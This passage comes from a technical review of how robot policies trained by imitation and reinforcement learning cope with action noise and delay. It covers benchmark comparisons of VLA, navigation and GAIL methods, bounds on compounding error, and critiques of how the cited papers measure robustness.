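| Zhang's RobustVLA | The same, with noise and two penalties | 88.5 | 53.1 | 22.7 |
| Zhang's RobustVLA with a curriculum | The same, with noise adjusted to the success rate | 88.9 | 53.3 | 21.8 |

The most informative comparison is between OpenVLA-OFT and RIPT-VLA, because RIPT-VLA is an OpenVLA-OFT model trained further with reinforcement learning. RIPT-VLA scored lower at every noise level, by 2.7, 4.2 and 1.9 points. If the episodes are independent, the standard errors of these differences are 1.1 to 1.6 points, so the first two are probably not due to chance in the rollouts. The gap was widest on the longest tasks, where RIPT-VLA succeeded in 28.6% of episodes at $\sigma = 0.2$ and OpenVLA-OFT in 36.0%.

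This suggests that reinforcement learning made the policy more fragile, but the tables can't confirm it because they don't include scores from clean runs, without added noise. If RIPT-VLA also scored about three points lower in clean runs, it would be a slightly worse policy but no more fragile. If it scored higher in clean runs, its loss under noise would be greater than the table suggests. The comparison also uses only one set of scores for each method and doesn't report variation between training seeds.

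Zhang's RobustVLA beat RIPT-VLA by 3.8 to 5.0 points, about three standard errors at each level. It beat OpenVLA-OFT by 0.8 to 2.0 points, less than two standard errors at all three levels. Online training with noise and penalties therefore seems to have recovered the performance that ordinary online training had lost, but without clearly improving on OpenVLA-OFT, the imitation policy that both started from.

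Three policies trained by reinforcement learning on recorded data averaged between 48.7% and 50.1% over the three noise levels, which is higher than π0 (46.1%) but lower than OpenVLA-OFT (53.5%). In this experiment, the underlying model mattered more than whether it was trained offline or online.

Zhang and colleagues base their two penalties on an upper limit for the return a policy loses in comparison with an expert:

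$$\text{loss} \le O\!\left(H L_r L_f^H\right)\left(\epsilon_{\text{offline}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i + \sigma\sqrt{d}\right).$$

Here $H$ is the length of the episode, and $L_r$ and $L_f$ limit how strongly the reward and the next state respond to a change. The term $\epsilon_{\text{offline}}$ is the error left over from imitation, $\delta_i$ is the largest change that the $i$-th of $N$ training updates makes to the policy, and $d$ is the number of action components. One penalty discourages large changes to the policy's average action in a single update, which keeps each $\delta_i$ small. The other discourages strong reactions to small changes in the observation.

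The formula is a reason to update the policy cautiously, but it doesn't explain why the updated policy should recover better from noise. Training doesn't change the noise term $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, and taken literally, the formula gives the lowest limit to a policy that has had no updates. A simpler explanation for the gain is that the method adds noise while the policy practises. In the version with a curriculum, the noise rises as the policy improves, up to $\sigma = 0.3$, the highest level in the test. The penalties may also contribute, since removing either one lowered the success rate in an experiment with rotated images and noise of 0.1.

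Online training did much better when Zhang and colleagues combined noise of 0.1 with rotated camera images. RIPT-VLA scored 78.2%, Zhang's method with a curriculum scored 82.1%, and OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.5%. However, on the longest tasks, RIPT-VLA scored 51.0% with rotated images alone and 72.2% with both rotation and noise. Noise is unlikely to have helped that much, so the two experiments probably used different settings. The advantage of online training in the combined test is therefore uncertain.

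In the same study, the ranking of faults depends on their size. Shifting the camera image by up to 30% reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 40.2%. With action noise, the success rate was 87.4% at a noise level of 0.1 and 20.7% at 0.3, so vision looks more fragile than action at the lower level and less fragile at the higher one.

### Navigation with noise from the agent's own choices

In vision-and-language navigation, an agent receives a written route description and moves through photographs of a real building, choosing a neighbouring viewpoint at each step until it stops. In *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve ScaleVLN, an agent trained by imitation. During training, their version, NavGRPO, tries each instruction eight times and learns to favour the attempts that scored above the average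 of the eight. The reward is higher when the agent stops close to the goal and lower when it takes detours.

They report the success rate, which counts an episode as successful if the agent stops within three metres of the goal, and success weighted by path length (SPL):

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i\,\frac{L_i^*}{\max(L_i, L_i^*)},$$

where $n$ is the number of episodes, $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $L_i^*$ is the shortest possible route and $L_i$ the distance travelled. A success by a route 25% longer than necessary counts as 0.8.

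Without noise, each agent takes its most probable action. In the first test, with probability $p$ at each step, it instead draws an action at random from its own action probabilities. In the second, it must take its *least* probable action for the first one, two or three steps. The results are averages over three seeds in buildings that neither agent was trained on.

| Test | Success, ScaleVLN | Success, NavGRPO | SPL, ScaleVLN | SPL, NavGRPO |
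|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.40 | 81.88 | 69.97 | 72.65 |
| p = 0.4 | 78.67 | 81.06 | 65.90 | 71.69 |
| p = 0.8 | 77.61 | 79.95 | 61.94 | 69.98 |
| Three forced errors | 74.16 | 75.35 | 47.77 | 62.66 |

At $p = 0.4$, NavGRPO lost 0.96 points of SPL and ScaleVLN lost 4.07, which Li and colleagues describe as 4.2 times better robustness. But the two agents' success rates fell by almost the same amount, 0.82 points for NavGRPO and 0.73 for ScaleVLN at $p = 0.4$, and 1.93 and 1.79 at $p = 0.8$. The difference in SPL therefore comes entirely from the length of the routes. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of successful episodes, which at $p = 0.8$ fell from 88% to 80% for ScaleVLN but only from 89% to 88% for NavGRPO. Reinforcement learning taught NavGRPO to get back on course without long detours, as its reward encouraged, but did not reduce the number of goals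 it missed because of noise.

The first test is also much milder than replacing actions uniformly at random. If the agent assigns probability $q$ to its preferred action, a random draw picks a different one with probability $1-q$, so noise changes $p(1-q)$ of its decisions. With $q = 0.95$ and $p = 0.4$, that is 2% of decisions, compared with 32% if the replacement were chosen uniformly from five actions at the same $p$. The replacements are also usually reasonable, since the agent rarely picks an action to which it assigns very low probability.

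Drawing the noise from each agent's own action probabilities also makes the comparison uneven. An agent that puts more probability on its top action receives less noise at the same $p$, and reinforcement learning may have had this effect on NavGRPO. NavGRPO also trained by sampling actions from its own probabilities, so the test repeats conditions from its training. A tester could check the first problem by counting how many actions changed for each agent, or avoid it by using the same replacement probabilities for both.

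Forced errors are a harsher test. After three of them, NavGRPO lost 10 points of SPL and ScaleVLN lost 22, although NavGRPO again lost slightly more in success rate (6.5 points against 5.2). Some of the SPL loss was unavoidable. If the shortest route is 10 metres and the forced moves take the agent 6 metres the wrong way, even a perfect navigator has to walk 22 metres in total and scores an SPL of only 0.45. Running a shortest-path planner after the same forced moves would show how much of each agent's loss was avoidable.

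### Adversarial imitation with a learned simulator

Chen and colleagues studied the legged robots that coped with noise but not with delay, comparing an older method, CMIL, with their own, RECON. Both methods train a policy by adversarial imitation inside a world model, a network that predicts what the environment will do next. The world model is unreliable in situations it has little data about, so CMIL penalises the policy for entering them. This protects the policy from the model's errors, but the robot then collects little data on states just off the expert's path, and it would need that data to recover.

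RECON adds a second policy, the explorer, used only to collect data. It seeks out states where the world model is uncertain and from which the main policy could still return to expert-like behaviour. In a 500-step episode, the explorer controls 150 steps in short bursts, and the main policy controls the other 350. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the explorer and test only the main policy. The table gives average returns for the first two tasks and success rates in per cent for the rest, with CMIL before the slash and RECON after it.

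| Task | Clean | Noise | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (standing) | 906 / 909 | 863 / 882 | 409 / 596 |
| Walker (running) | 421 / 594 | 402 / 573 | 133 / 185 |
| Drawer | 100 / 100 | 100 / 96.7 | 95 / 96.7 |
| Faucet | 30 / 70 | 15 / 75 | 5 / 85 |
| Handle | 75 / 70 | 67.5 / 77.5 | 80 / 80 |
| Hammer | 0 / 2.5 | 8.3 / 6.3 | 8.3 / 26.3 |
| U-Maze | 40 / 45 | 31.7 / 38.3 | 36.7 / 44.2 |
| PointMaze | 41.3 / 100 | 42 / 99 | 30.3 / 100 |

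RECON scored higher under noise on six of the eight tasks, but much of that lead was already present in clean runs. On Walker, it led by 173 points in clean runs and 171 with noise. On PointMaze, it led by 59 percentage points in clean runs and 57 with noise. The explorer produced better policies on those tasks, and the noise in this test ($\sigma$ no higher than 0.10) barely affected either method.

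Delay separates the methods more clearly, though not always in the same direction. On Hopper, RECON kept 66% of its clean return and CMIL kept 45%. On Walker, both kept between 31% and 32%, but RECON lost more in absolute terms because its clean return was higher. RECON's success rate on the faucet task rose from 70% in clean runs to 85% with delay, and on the hammer task from 2.5% to 26.3%. Delay may have freed a stuck policy, but chance differences between a few episodes are at least as likely an explanation. With three training seeds and unexpected improvements this large, the smaller gains and losses in the table don't support a conclusion about any single task.

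### Long blocks of actions

Delay is relevant to VLAs because executing actions in blocks also delays corrections. If a policy executes $k$ actions per observation, the last action is based on an observation that is $k-1$ steps old.

With Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ on LIBERO's scale, the hand's typical error along each axis is 1.1 cm after a 5-step block and 3.5 cm after a 50-step block. A constant bias of 0.03 produces errors of 0.75 cm and 7.5 cm. Executing ten times as many actions per observation therefore roughly triples the error from random noise and multiplies the error from a bias by ten.

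The policy can correct the error at the next observation, but that may be too late. If the plan is to close the gripper at step 30 of a 50-step block, the gripper closes then even if noise has carried the hand past the object. The robot may knock the object over and then be in a situation that no demonstration covers. The same error halfway through a movement across empty space would usually do no harm.

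A tester can measure how much of a policy's performance loss under noise comes from late correction by keeping the weights fixed and varying only the number of actions executed per observation. Each setting needs both clean and perturbed runs, because changing this number can alter performance even without noise. If executing fewer actions per observation reduces the loss, the policy can correct its errors but normally gets the information too late. If it makes no difference, the policy probably never learned to correct them.

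### Why the scores cannot be ranked across papers

Both LIBERO studies tested π0 with Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.3$. Guo and colleagues report 31.4% success, and Zhang and colleagues report 18.4%. This 13-point gap for nominally the same policy is larger than any gain under Gaussian noise that either RobustVLA method achieved over its starting policy. Guo's method scored 36.0% at this noise level and Zhang's scored 22.7%, but that difference is therefore not a sound reason to rank Guo's method higher.

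Guo and colleagues evaluated the publicly released π0 model, while Zhang and colleagues reproduced π0 with LeRobot, an open-source robotics library. Differences in clipping, noise on the gripper command and the number of actions executed per observation could each widen the gap further. Without a noise-free score from Zhang and colleagues, we cannot tell whether their π0 was more sensitive to noise or simply less capable.

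Scores from the other two studies are even harder to compare. A loss of 0.96 points of SPL in a building and a loss of 21 points of return on a running robot have no common unit, and neither does the noise that caused them. Comparisons within a study are safer because every policy faces the same tasks and noise, but the developers of one method chose those conditions and the settings for the competing methods. Independent testers could reduce that problem by running the released weights of several methods under one protocol, with clean runs, matched starts and a record of the actions the robot executed.

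## How small disturbances grow over an episode

A disturbance can do harm long after it ends. Once a push has moved a robot away from the states its demonstrations cover, each wrong action can lead to a worse one. Researchers call this compounding error. Behavioural cloning alone is enough to produce it, so a policy trained without any reinforcement learning can score well in clean runs and fail under noise.

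### A policy that looks perfect until something pushes it

Consider a robot whose state is a single number $x_t$, its distance from a line it should follow. At each step,

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + a_t.$$

Without any action, a deviation grows by 20% a step. The expert's action is $a_t = -0.7x_t$, which makes the next state $0.5x_t$, so a deviation halves at every step. The imitator's action is $a_t = -0.15x_t$, which steers in the right direction but too weakly, so the deviation still grows by 5% a step.

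If every demonstration starts at zero, the expert never leaves the line and never has to act. The recordings then contain only one pair, state 0 and action 0, and both rules fit it exactly. The imitator has no prediction error, its clean runs are identical to the expert's, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not change this. Ten steps after a single push of 0.01, the expert's deviation has shrunk to 0.00001, while the imitator's has grown to 0.016. It reaches 0.11 after 50 steps and 1.3 after 100.

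The table adds two more rules. Its last column gives the typical deviation after 100 steps when Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ disturbs every action.

| Action | Growth factor per step | 50 steps after a push of 0.01 | 100 steps after the push | Noise at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.70x (expert) | 0.50 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 | 0.012 |
| −0.25x | 0.95 | 0.0008 | 0.00006 | 0.032 |
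| −0.20x | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| −0.15x (imitator) | 1.05 | 0.11 | 1.3 | 4.1 |

With a factor of exactly 1, the errors add up without growing, which gives the drift of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ for uncorrected noise. If one policy has a factor slightly below 1 and another slightly above it, a small difference in their actions leads to a large difference in where the robot ends up. At a deviation of 0.01, the rules −0.25x and −0.15x choose actions that differ by only 0.001, but after 100 steps of noise the robot using the first rule is typically 0.03 from the line and the robot using the second is about 4 from it.

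Clean runs would reveal the imitator's flaw if they started away from the line. If the imitator started 0.1 away, it would be 13 away after 100 steps. Its mean squared prediction error over 100 steps of the expert's path would still be only 0.00004, because the expert returns to the line within a few steps and stays there, where the two rules agree.

To test for this growth in a real policy, a tester can apply one impulse, subtract the clean run from the perturbed run at each step, and plot the logarithm of the difference against time. Growth at a constant percentage rate gives a rising straight line. In the example, the deviation is 0.016 after 10 steps and 0.027 after 20, a ratio of 1.63, or 5% a step. The episode must continue long enough after the impulse for the growth to be visible, since a deviation growing 5% a step takes 14 steps to double. Testing a robot with many joints also requires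 impulses in several directions, because deviations may grow in one direction and die out in the others.

### Why errors can cost the square of the episode length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the harm from compounding errors grows at most with the square of the episode's length. The bound applies when each action is either right or wrong, as with joystick moves. Let the imitator's error rate $e$ be the probability that its action differs from the expert's, averaged over the $T$ steps of an episode and measured in the states the expert visits. Each step has a penalty between 0 and 1.

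To derive the bound, imagine the expert and the imitator starting in the same state and meeting the same chance events. Until they first disagree, they stay in identical states. The probability that they first disagree at step $t$ is therefore at most $e_t$, the imitator's error rate at that step in the expert's states. In the worst case, the imitator then pays 1 at every remaining step while the expert would have paid nothing, a difference of $T-t+1$. Adding up the possibilities gives

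$$\text{cost}(\pi) - \text{cost}(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t = eT^2,$$

where $\pi$ is the imitator and $\pi^*$ the expert.

With $e = 0.001$ and 100 steps, the imitator would average 0.1 errors per episode if it were returned to the expert's path after each one. The bound on the extra cost is 10 for 100 steps, 40 for 200 steps, and 1,000 for 1,000 steps. Since 1,000 is also the maximum cost of a 1,000-step episode, the bound gives no information at that length.

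Errors can compound this badly in some tasks. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which the expert's cost is zero and the extra cost reaches $eT^2$. This happens when a policy makes all its errors at the first step and can never recover from them. The paper also cites a sequence-prediction task in which each prediction takes the previous one as input. By the paper's formula, an error rate of 0.001 leads to 4.7 wrong predictions in a sequence of 100.

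The derivation assumes nothing about how the environment responds to a wrong action, so it has to cover tasks where the imitator can never recover from an error. Ross and colleagues also prove a tighter bound for tasks that allow recovery. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. The proof starts with the expert in control of the whole episode, then switches control to the imitator one step at a time, beginning with the first. Each switch adds at most $u$, and only if the imitator and the expert would choose different actions. The total extra cost is therefore at most $u\,e'\,T$, where $e'$ is the imitator's error rate in the states it visits itself.

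Growth is now proportional to $T$, but $e'$ can't be estimated from the prediction error on demonstrations. An imitator can have an error rate of zero on the expert's path and 100% off it, as in the worked example, where its action is wrong at every state except zero. The expert's skill at recovering keeps $u$ small but doesn't make the imitator better at recovering. A noise test gives a rough estimate of $u$. If the expert's return falls by two points when random replacement changes ten of its actions per episode, each wrong action reduces the return by about 0.2 points on average, although the worst one may reduce it by much more.

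Long episodes also supply more training data, which partly offsets the quadratic growth. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) summarises a later result for behavioural cloning with log-loss, a penalty that rises as the policy assigns less probability to the expert's action. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to a set of $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, $n$ demonstrations limit the extra cost to the order of $T\log|\Pi|/n$. This agrees with Ross and Bagnell's bound, because the expected number of errors per episode, $eT$, is then of the order of $\log|\Pi|/n$, and multiplying it by $T$ gives the same result.

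### Why continuous actions are harder to imitate

Counting errors stops being useful when actions are continuous, because a torque of 0.4999 instead of 0.5 counts as an error. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) makes this precise for functions of one variable whose slope never exceeds 1. From $n$ exact samples, a learner can get within about $1/n$ of such a function and still match it exactly almost nowhere. Its error rate is then 1, and the bound becomes $T^2$, which exceeds the largest total loss possible in an episode. Rounding actions would let nearly correct actions count as correct, but the rounding errors can grow from step to step.

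In the worked example, the robot shares the blame, since its deviations grow by 20% a step if nobody acts. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that an imitator can cause exponential growth even in a system that settles down by itself. Their condition for settling down compares two runs with slightly different starting states, $x_1$ and $x'_1$, and slightly different actions:

$$\|x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^t\,\|x_1 - x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|a_k - a'_k\|, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1.$$

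The influence of every past difference fades by a factor of $\rho$ per step. This must hold for the system both on its own and under the expert's control. The expert and the dynamics are also deterministic and smooth, so small changes in the state never cause jumps.

Even under these conditions, there are families of problems in which exponential growth is unavoidable for an ordinary imitator. In each family, some algorithm can learn to predict the expert's actions with an error of the order of $\epsilon_n$, which shrinks as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows. But for any algorithm that returns smooth, deterministic policies, at least one problem in the family has an extra cost of at least

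$$c\,\min\left\{1.05^T \epsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\},$$

where $c$ is a constant, $L$ limits how fast the policy's action may change with the state, and $M$ limits how sharply that rate of change may itself vary. The factor $1.05^T$ is 131 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. More demonstrations make the initial error smaller, but at 5% growth a step, halving it delays the failure by only 14 steps.

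### Two systems with identical demonstrations

Simchowitz and colleagues base their proof on two systems that a learner cannot tell apart using the demonstrations. With one choice of their adjustable parameter, the state has two parts, $x$ and $y$, and the policy adds an action $a$ to $x$ and $b$ to $y$.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.2x + 0.3y + a | −0.95x + 0.3y + a |
| Next y | −0.3x + 0.6y + b | 0.6y + b |
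| Expert's a | −1.2x − 0.3y | 0.95x − 0.3y |
| Expert's b | 0.3x | 0 |

Both systems return to zero if left alone. In system 1, a deviation in $x$ pulls $y$ in the opposite direction, and $y$ then pulls $x$ back. Each expert also brings its system to zero.

Suppose every demonstration starts with $x = 0$. Both experts then play $a = -0.3y$ and $b = 0$, which keeps $x$ at zero while $y$ shrinks by 40% a step. The recordings are identical, so the imitator can learn the response to $y$ from them but not the response to $x$. If it adds $gx$ to its action $a$, the next value of $x$ is $(1.2+g)x$ in system 1 and $(-0.95+g)x$ in system 2. A deviation shrinks in system 1 only if $g$ lies between −2.2 and −0.2, and in system 2 only if $g$ lies between −0.05 and 1.95. These ranges do not overlap, so no choice of $g$ shrinks deviations in both systems. The best compromise, $g = -0.125$, lets deviations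 grow by 7.5% a step in both.

Both systems are stable without control, so taking no action would have been safe. In system 1, the imitator causes instability by copying the expert accurately. Its action $-0.3y$ cancels the pull of $y$ on $x$ that kept the system stable, and the demonstrations never show how the expert replaces that pull.

In the full proof, the initial push comes from the imitator's own error. Half of the episodes start in another region, where the expert's first action is hard to learn exactly. The expert goes straight to zero, while the imitator misses by a small amount in the $x$ direction. Action noise in a test provides the same kind of push, at a size the tester chooses. If an imitator's own errors are around 0.000001, a deviation that grows by 5% a step needs about 280 steps to reach 1, so a shorter run without added noise might look faultless. A deviation that starts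 at 0.01 gets there in about 95 steps.

### Which policies and data avoid the growth

The theorem covers any method that learns only from recorded demonstrations, including reinforcement learning on recorded data, as long as it produces the kind of policy described. It does not cover GAIL as normally trained, because GAIL trains by interacting with the environment and could learn how the system responds. The theorem also assumes that the learner does not know the dynamics. A learner that knew them could reject every policy that fails to stabilise the system.

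Adding a fixed kind of random noise to a smooth policy does not help, but other departures from the assumptions can help. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate these departures with a system whose next state is either $\rho x + a$ or $-\rho x + a$. The policy is given $\rho$ (for example, $\rho = 1.2$) but not the sign.

A policy with memory can infer the sign after observing one step, then cancel the deviation. It can also alternate between $-1.2x$ and $1.2x$ without inferring the sign. In either system, one of these two actions cancels the deviation, which grows to at most 2.4 times its original size before then.

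A policy without memory can choose between the same two actions at random, with equal probability, at every step. Half the time it cancels the deviation, and otherwise it multiplies it by 2.4. After a push of 0.01, the deviation has a 97% chance of being gone within five steps and a 3% chance of having grown to 0.8. The theorem does not apply to this policy because the size of the random component depends on the state. A deterministic policy can do something similar by switching between the two actions in nested rings around zero, but its response is then far from smooth.

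For a broad class of random policies, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the error either still grows exponentially or falls more slowly than the prediction error as demonstrations are added. Their result uses an error measure that gives more weight to rare, severe failures, which suits a policy that usually recovers but occasionally fails badly.

Ordinary behavioural cloning can avoid exponential growth if the expert's states are spread out in every direction and the prediction error is small enough, because the recordings then show how the expert responds to deviations. In the pair of systems above, a few demonstrations with $x$ away from zero would determine $g$. Adding noise while recording demonstrations is one way to spread out the states.

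If the system is unstable without the expert, there may be no policy that helps. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed problems in which the extra cost at least doubles with every step, up to a limit, for any algorithm that learns only from the expert's recordings. Their construction needs many dimensions (at least 43 for an episode of 100 steps), and some unstable systems are easier, including the one with the unknown sign.

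Both cases occur in robotics. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, point out that many robot arms take position commands, which a fast low-level controller tracks. The policy is therefore commanding a stable system, the arm and its controller together. A legged robot that falls over when its motors stop is closer to the unstable case. Zhang and colleagues also prove that executing actions in blocks can prevent disturbances from growing exponentially in stable systems. Blocks delay the policy's corrections, which is a drawback when the corrections are good but helps here because the corrections cause the growth.

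Simchowitz and colleagues tested several policies on a simulated version of their stable construction. As they trained a standard network by behavioural cloning, its prediction error on held-out data fell while its deviation in rollouts rose. Diffusion policies did better, and executing their actions in blocks improved them further. Random actions caused larger deviations than the trained policies at first, but those deviations stopped growing and ended up smaller than those of every learned policy. The experiment confirms that the effect can appear with ordinary training software. It provides little evidence of how often real tasks resemble the construction, which they designed to be hard.

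Cao and Xie give a more favourable result for policies that choose from a finite set of actions, as VLAs do when they divide each action component into bins. Rounding an action to its bin introduces an error even if the policy always predicts the right bin. They prove that the resulting loss in performance grows only polynomially with the episode's length if the system is stable and the policy's action probabilities satisfy a smoothness condition. In its strict form, the condition requires each action's probability to change little between nearby states. A deterministic policy violates this at the edge between two bins, where a tiny change in the state switches it from one action to another.

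This does not contradict the exponential result, because the experts in that proof are smooth only in the ordinary sense, which is not enough to satisfy the condition. Cao and Xie show that a policy whose action changes only gradually with the state can still lead to exponential growth. How the actions are divided into bins also matters. Equal bins limit the rounding error everywhere, but bins learned from demonstrations can be accurate on the expert's path and still break the smoothness condition.

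The VLAs in the noise tests may therefore not behave like the imitator in the worked example. π0 generates its actions from random numbers, and many VLAs execute actions in blocks, so these policies fall outside the narrow class the theorem covers. Their losses under noise may come from compounding error, tight task tolerances or both. An impulse test would help distinguish the two, because a deviation that shrinks after the impulse but still spoils a grasp suggests a tight tolerance.

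### Why nearly identical checkpoints score differently

*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* found that the return of cloned policies swings during training, and traced these swings to the randomness of the updates. Each update uses a small random batch of the data, so the weights keep changing slightly. Compounding error also helps to explain the swings, because the effects of these small changes grow over an episode.

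The main experiments used 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each from Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. The expert and the simulator were deterministic, and the imitator was the same type of network as the expert. The swings persisted even when every training step used fresh demonstrations, so a shortage of data was not the cause. Across 278 variations of the training procedure, larger networks, other architectures and standard regularisation did not solve the problem. Much larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate reduced the swings considerably, but they made training slower or required more computation.

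Such small movements can matter for the one-dimensional robot. Suppose training updates keep moving the imitator's rule between $-0.26x$ and $-0.18x$. At a deviation of 0.01, the two rules' actions differ by 0.0008, so the prediction loss hardly changes. But the growth factor moves between 0.94 and 1.02. Two hundred steps after a push of 0.01, a checkpoint with a factor of 0.94 has returned to the line, while one with a factor of 1.02 is 0.52 away from it.

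Averaging the weights over many updates was the most effective remedy that added little cost. If $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after update $t$, the average $\bar\theta_t$ follows

$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\bar\theta_t + \gamma\,\theta_{t+1},$$

where $\gamma$ is a small number that sets how quickly old weights lose influence. Training continues from the ordinary weights, and only the saved policy uses the average. In every setup tested, averaging reduced the swings in return, and it never lowered performance.

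In the one-dimensional example, the average rule would be about $-0.22x$, with a growth factor of 0.98, so deviations would die out. This works because the rules are centred on the stable side. If they were centred on $-0.15x$, the average would consistently fail. Averaging removes the randomness of the updates, but it cannot add a response that is missing from the demonstrations.

The size of the effect depends on the task. The swings were smaller for the simulated humanoid than for Walker2d. In an independent check, Daniel Pfrommer found the effect harmless for a simulated quadcopter moving in two dimensions, but less so for diffusion policies on PushT, a block-pushing task.

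### What this means for testing one checkpoint

A noise test on one checkpoint measures the brittleness of that checkpoint, and one saved a few updates earlier or later may behave differently. Suppose the last five checkpoints of a training run lose 3, 4, 5, 6 and 32 points under the same noise. A tester who picks one at random has an 80% chance of reporting a loss of 6 points or less, although the average loss is 10.

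The tester can check how stable the result is by choosing several late checkpoints in advance, putting each through the same matched runs and reporting every loss. If the losses are similar, the choice of checkpoint matters little. If they differ, dividing the same number of rollouts among more checkpoints will usually describe the training run better than measuring one very precisely. Checkpoints from one run share their initialisation and most of their training history, so they cannot replace policies from different training seeds.

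If a robot will run averaged weights, the test should use them too. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* measured returns without adding action noise, so its results do not establish that averaging makes a policy less brittle. Testing the ordinary and averaged weights from the same update, with and without that noise, would measure this directly.

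## What imitation learning inherits from reinforcement learning

A policy trained without reinforcement learning can still fail under noise because of compounding error. Critics argue that GAIL and similar methods, which do use reinforcement learning, inherit its instability. They say that reinforcement learning makes adversarial training erratic and that erratic training produces brittle policies. There is good evidence for the first claim, but the second has much less support, and some results contradict it.

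### How GAIL trains a policy

GAIL trains two networks in alternation. The policy $\pi_\theta$ chooses actions, and the classifier $D_\phi(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a state and action came from the expert. (Some papers use $D$ for the probability that they came from the imitator.) Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the program records the states and actions.
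2. The classifier trains on these recordings and on the demonstrations by minimising
$$\ell(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log D_\phi(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{imitator}}\big[\log(1-D_\phi(s,a))\big].$$
3. The program gives each recorded pair the reward $r(s,a) = -\log(1-D_\phi(s,a))$.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy's weights so that it collects more of this reward, and the next round begins with new rollouts.

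A pair that the classifier rates 90% likely to be the expert's receives a reward of 2.30, one rated 50% receives 0.69, and one rated 10% receives 0.11. In their experiments, Qi and colleagues updated the policy three times for each update of the classifier.

The reward changes as the policy improves. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020), in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, show that with the best possible classifier it equals

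$$r(s,a) = \log\left(1 + \frac{p_E(s,a)}{p_\pi(s,a)}\right),$$

where $p_E$ and $p_\pi$ are the frequencies with which the expert and the imitator visit that pair. Suppose the expert brakes at a certain bend four times as often as the imitator. Braking there then earns $\log 5 = 1.61$, so the imitator learns to brake more. Once it brakes as often as the expert, the reward is 0.69, and if it overshoots to four times the expert's rate, the reward is only 0.22. The same action has lost 86% of its reward although nothing in the environment has changed.

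### Where instability enters the loop

The changing reward is partly useful, because it keeps pushing the imitator towards behaviour it has neglected. But each policy update also optimises a reward that the next classifier update will change. Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the gap between the expert's and the learner's rewards over the first 100,000 interactions of a GAIL-style method. The learner slowly improved on the current reward, but the classifier kept finding new differences and widening the gap.

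Early in training, the reward can also carry almost no information. If the classifier can easily distinguish the imitator from the expert, it may rate one action 0.1% likely to be the expert's and a better one 0.2%. The rewards are then 0.001 and 0.002, and such a small difference does little to push the policy towards the better action, especially since each update relies on a limited number of random rollouts.

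Starting from a good policy does not solve this problem. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) started adversarial training from a behavioural clone. The policy usually got worse quickly, because the classifier and the critic (the network that estimates future reward) still had random weights and provided a poor training signal. By the end of training, starting from the clone had helped very little on most tasks.

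That experiment was part of a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. Orsini and colleagues randomly varied more than 50 design choices across ten combinations of task and demonstrator, using simulated walking robots and a five-fingered hand. Rescaling the observations often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement-learning algorithm, but it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The classifier's best learning rate could be 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, and the best rate depended strongly on the technique used to keep the classifier from overfitting.

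The best settings also differed between human and program-generated demonstrations. A reward formula called AIRL worked best with program-generated demonstrations, while GAIL's original formula worked better with human ones. A developer who tunes a method on program-generated demonstrations may therefore choose the wrong settings for a robot that learns from people.

These results show how sensitive adversarial imitation is to its settings, but not how often an ordinary training run fails. Orsini and colleagues compared options by the 95th percentile of their scores, roughly what a developer could expect from the best of 13 random configurations. They also measured returns without added action noise and averaged them over all of training, so a configuration could rank highly by learning quickly, even if its policies couldn't withstand a disturbance.

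Wang and colleagues give more direct evidence that the random seed matters. With identical settings, two of five GAIL training runs on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, ended with a poor policy. On Ant, even the best of five GAIL policies scored only 1,013, against the expert's 4,821. A small change to the reward formula, using the classifier's output $D$ directly so that the reward stays between 0 and 1, raised that score to 3,413.

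The best Humanoid policy averaged 8,781 over 50 episodes, with a standard deviation of 3,113 because it occasionally crashed. Wang and colleagues added no noise and used the policy without random actions, so slight differences in the starting state were probably enough to cause the crashes. This is a sign of fragility in a finished adversarial policy, but without a clone of similar quality to compare it with, it is unclear whether reinforcement learning was responsible.

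GAIL's reward is always positive, so in tasks where a fall ends the episode, the imitator gets more reward by staying up longer. Orsini and colleagues found that much of the learning in such tasks seemed to come from this bias toward survival rather than from imitation. The bias could help in a noise test, since a policy that has learned to avoid falling may recover from a disturbance in a way its expert never demonstrated.

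The bias hurts performance when the task is to finish and stop. Wang and colleagues used ten human demonstrations to train imitators to land a simulated spacecraft. When a crash ended the episode, two versions of GAIL scored 258 and 251, close to the expert's 254. When every episode ran to the time limit, they scored 170 and −69 (the paper's two tables differ on which version got which score). GAIL sometimes hovered at the landing site to keep collecting reward.

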